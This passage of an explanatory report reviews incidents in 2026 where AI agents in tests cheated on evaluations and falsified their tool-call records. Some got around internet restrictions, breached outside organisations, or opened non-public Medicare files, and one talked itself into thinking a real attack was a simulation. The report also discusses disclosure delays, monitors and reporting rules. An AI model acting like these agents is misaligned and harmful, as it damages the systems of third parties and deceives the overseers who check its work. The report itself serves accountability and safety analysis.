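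Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many of the agents had started looking for ways to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. The attack seemed mostly aimed at finding out how the automated scorer worked. An organisation that knows impossible tasks were a cause can help prevent a repeat by checking its tests for them, as well as by strengthening the barriers around the tests.

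In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent made the record of its tool calls show a different command from the one it ran. All the examples were small in scale, but investigators should still compare that record with logs the agent could not have altered.

The investigation was narrow, as METR acknowledges. It mostly covered July 7 to July 13, so it barely touched the warnings of June 27 and July 5. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a description of the scope and terms, although METR says it disclosed any important omissions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. It also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and it says they were often unreliable.

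METR also admits that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions. The NTSB doesn't face this problem, because an airline cannot refuse an investigation.

There is good independent evidence about what the agents did, but none about whether OpenAI's new rules will work. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for investigations in which independent researchers would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs where possible, and judge whether the developer's countermeasures address the causes. A full investigation might take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts first.

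### The escape of September 20

On September 20, less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan, another of its agents got around a restriction on internet access during a training run and put questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run, and by September 25 it had announced a pause in "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, so the September 20 incident may not have been the only reason.

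OpenAI was still introducing the new controls when the agent escaped, and they may not yet have applied where it was running, so the escape does not prove that they had failed. It does show that outsiders shouldn't treat a problem as fixed just because a plan to fix it has been published. United's representative made this mistake in 1974 when he assumed that the Dulles controllers had changed their practice.

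OpenAI's response was stricter than in June, when staff had let the run continue. This time it stopped the run and then paused much more than that run. This suggests the rule about when to stop had changed in practice, even though the barriers were still inadequate.

### Anthropic's breaches of three organisations

Two days after OpenAI's July 21 announcement, Anthropic began searching its own test records. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote in a letter that the earliest breach took place in April and went undetected for roughly three months. It added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

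In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had watched some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The biggest gap was in tests run by outside organisations, and the breaches happened during such tests. The test environment was supposed to be sealed, but somebody had left its internet connection open by mistake.

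The prompts also contributed, because they told the models that they had no internet access and were in a simulation. In one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website. According to the letter from Casar's office, one model correctly recognised that its next step would be a real attack if the environment was real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic calls this motivated reasoning and lists it as one of two faults in the models' behaviour, along with a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

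Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and asked the organisations that run them to commit to new practices:

- by default, keep the agent off the internet, and check before every test that the environment is sealed
- confirm that the agent can complete the task without going out of bounds
- state in every prompt what the agent may and may not touch
- monitor the agent throughout, and end the test if it goes outside those limits.

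The guidance also covers prompt wording. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". This easy change is sensible because the new sentence still applies if someone leaves a connection open again, whereas the old one would be false and give the agent a reason to doubt what it sees.

Anthropic built a monitor for its own tests that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and added a version of the monitor designed to avoid teaching the model to evade it. According to the post, Anthropic also reassigned about 150 engineers to security and related work, but that effort began in April, before anyone knew of the breaches, so it was not a response to them.

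Both companies had also let people overrule correct warnings. Anthropic's reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated flags on flawed training tasks as false alarms, which kept those tasks in use longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and OpenAI has similarly made it harder to let a flagged run continue.

Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks were part of the cause. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks that an AI could complete by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that it did so in April, because Anthropic used only tasks already known to be open to cheating, which it tries to filter out of its normal training.

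The outside check was still a plan at the end of August, when Anthropic wrote that it intended to work with METR on an independent review. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since turned an incident into a permanent test, in which the agent gets a task it cannot complete within its limits.

### The Medicare files and the delay in telling Australia

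The agent that opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal was also in a test. According to OpenAI, the breach occurred while the company was evaluating an unreleased model (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The agent's task was to research medical spending, much like what a paying customer might request.

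Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament on November 23. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different health agency. It then got into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 am on June 19 (June 18 in the US).

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
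|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare's systems | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office hears of it | 92 |

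OpenAI found the breach only because it was searching old records after the Hugging Face attack. It then waited about four weeks. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, says in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

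This was a bad reason to wait. The agent had got in through a flaw in the portal, which Services Australia could not repair until it knew about it. For those four weeks, OpenAI knew about the flaw, and someone malicious could have found it too. OpenAI says the agent did not reach patients' records, but it could have said so in a short message on August 12.

The government was mostly responsible for the last nine days of delay, although OpenAI made the delay more likely by describing the matter as a "security vulnerability" and emailing it to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff treated the email as a routine tip, checked whether the flaw was real and passed the news upwards only gradually. If OpenAI had stated in the first line that an AI agent had already broken in, the news might have reached the Prime Minister's office much sooner.

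### The new rules in Australia

At the hearing on October 6, Kwon said that OpenAI had learned to inform people "even with partial information". This goes further than its promise to alert bodies in Singapore once it was confident that an incident had occurred. OpenAI has extended its search of past tests back to November 2025. By the time of the hearing, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. Those notices matter more than the promise because they reached people who might otherwise never have known.

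The Australian government's response was the only one of the five to begin changing the law. On November 10, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This is weaker than the mandate described in the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, so no company has a new legal duty yet.

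The proposal would cover "misaligned behaviour" as well as attacks by agents. If the law keeps that wording, it could apply to events far below the thresholds in California and New York. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies which report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties. This resembles the waiver for American pilots. The length of the deadline will matter because a long one would let companies investigate before reporting, as OpenAI did.

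OpenAI will probably face no penalty. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported in September that an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges. The federal police later told parliament they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The outside checks were stronger than in the other cases, though still incomplete. Parliament questioned OpenAI in public and obtained the government's emails, which is why so much of the timeline is known. The government published the rapid review's recommendations but not its findings. The review was carried out with help from Services Australia, whose portal had the flaw and whose staff had missed the email sent to its inbox.

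### Which cases needed a confidential channel

The table shows separately how long the company took to learn of the failure and how long it then took to tell those affected, because different rules can shorten each delay.

| Case | Setting | Before the company knew | Before those affected knew | Main rule change | Who decided | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Ordinary use | Days at most | The customer noticed first | Development kept apart from live data | Replit | None known |
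| Amazon | Ordinary use | Probably hours | Outage visible at once, possible cause about two months later | Second person reviews access to live systems | Amazon | None known |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Testing | Nine days | Victim noticed first, and learned the source within a day of OpenAI | Pause unless staff can show the alert is false | OpenAI | METR and Redwood, on the agents' behaviour only |
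| Anthropic | Testing by outside organisations | About three months for the earliest breach | Public disclosure a week after the search began | Sealed tests, explicit limits, live monitoring | Anthropic | METR review planned |
| OpenAI and Medicare | Testing | Up to 54 days | 29 more days | Notify early, with a reporting law planned | OpenAI, then the Australian government | Parliament, and a government review with unpublished findings |

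Amazon's outage is the best fit for a confidential reporting channel because it did little harm, the staff involved understood it, and Amazon had no obvious reason to publicise it. If one of its engineers had reported it to a neutral body in December, other companies could have learned to check their agents' permissions two months earlier, without an argument about whether to blame the AI. Replit's case became public anyway, but a confidential channel could have collected similar complaints from customers with smaller online followings.

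A neutral body could also have helped with the warnings inside OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported on September 7 that OpenAI had failed to disclose an earlier incident in which its agents took over a German wiki site. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks and executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff. Whichever account is right, the employees had found no better way to raise the issue than telling a journalist. If a neutral body had received their account and a report of the June 27 alert, it might have recognised the pattern before the attack on Hugging Face.

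Warning other developers could also have helped. Anthropic found its breaches because OpenAI announced its own. That announcement is the clearest example here of one organisation's report changing another's rules. If OpenAI had shared the June alert through an exchange such as SAFE, which the industry proposed only after the July attack, Anthropic might have started looking almost four weeks sooner. That would have been too late to prevent the April breach, but it might have stopped later ones.

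Once an agent has entered someone else's systems, a confidential report is too slow and leaves out too much to help the owner. Hugging Face needed to know which credentials the agents had taken, and Services Australia needed to know which portal to repair. De-identification would have removed these details. Both organisations needed a direct message to someone who could act on it that day, and so did the three that Anthropic's models breached. The companies could have sent a fuller, de-identified account to a shared exchange afterwards.

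But faster notice would not have helped those three organisations between April and July, because Anthropic did not know about the breaches either. It needed to review more of its transcripts to find them.
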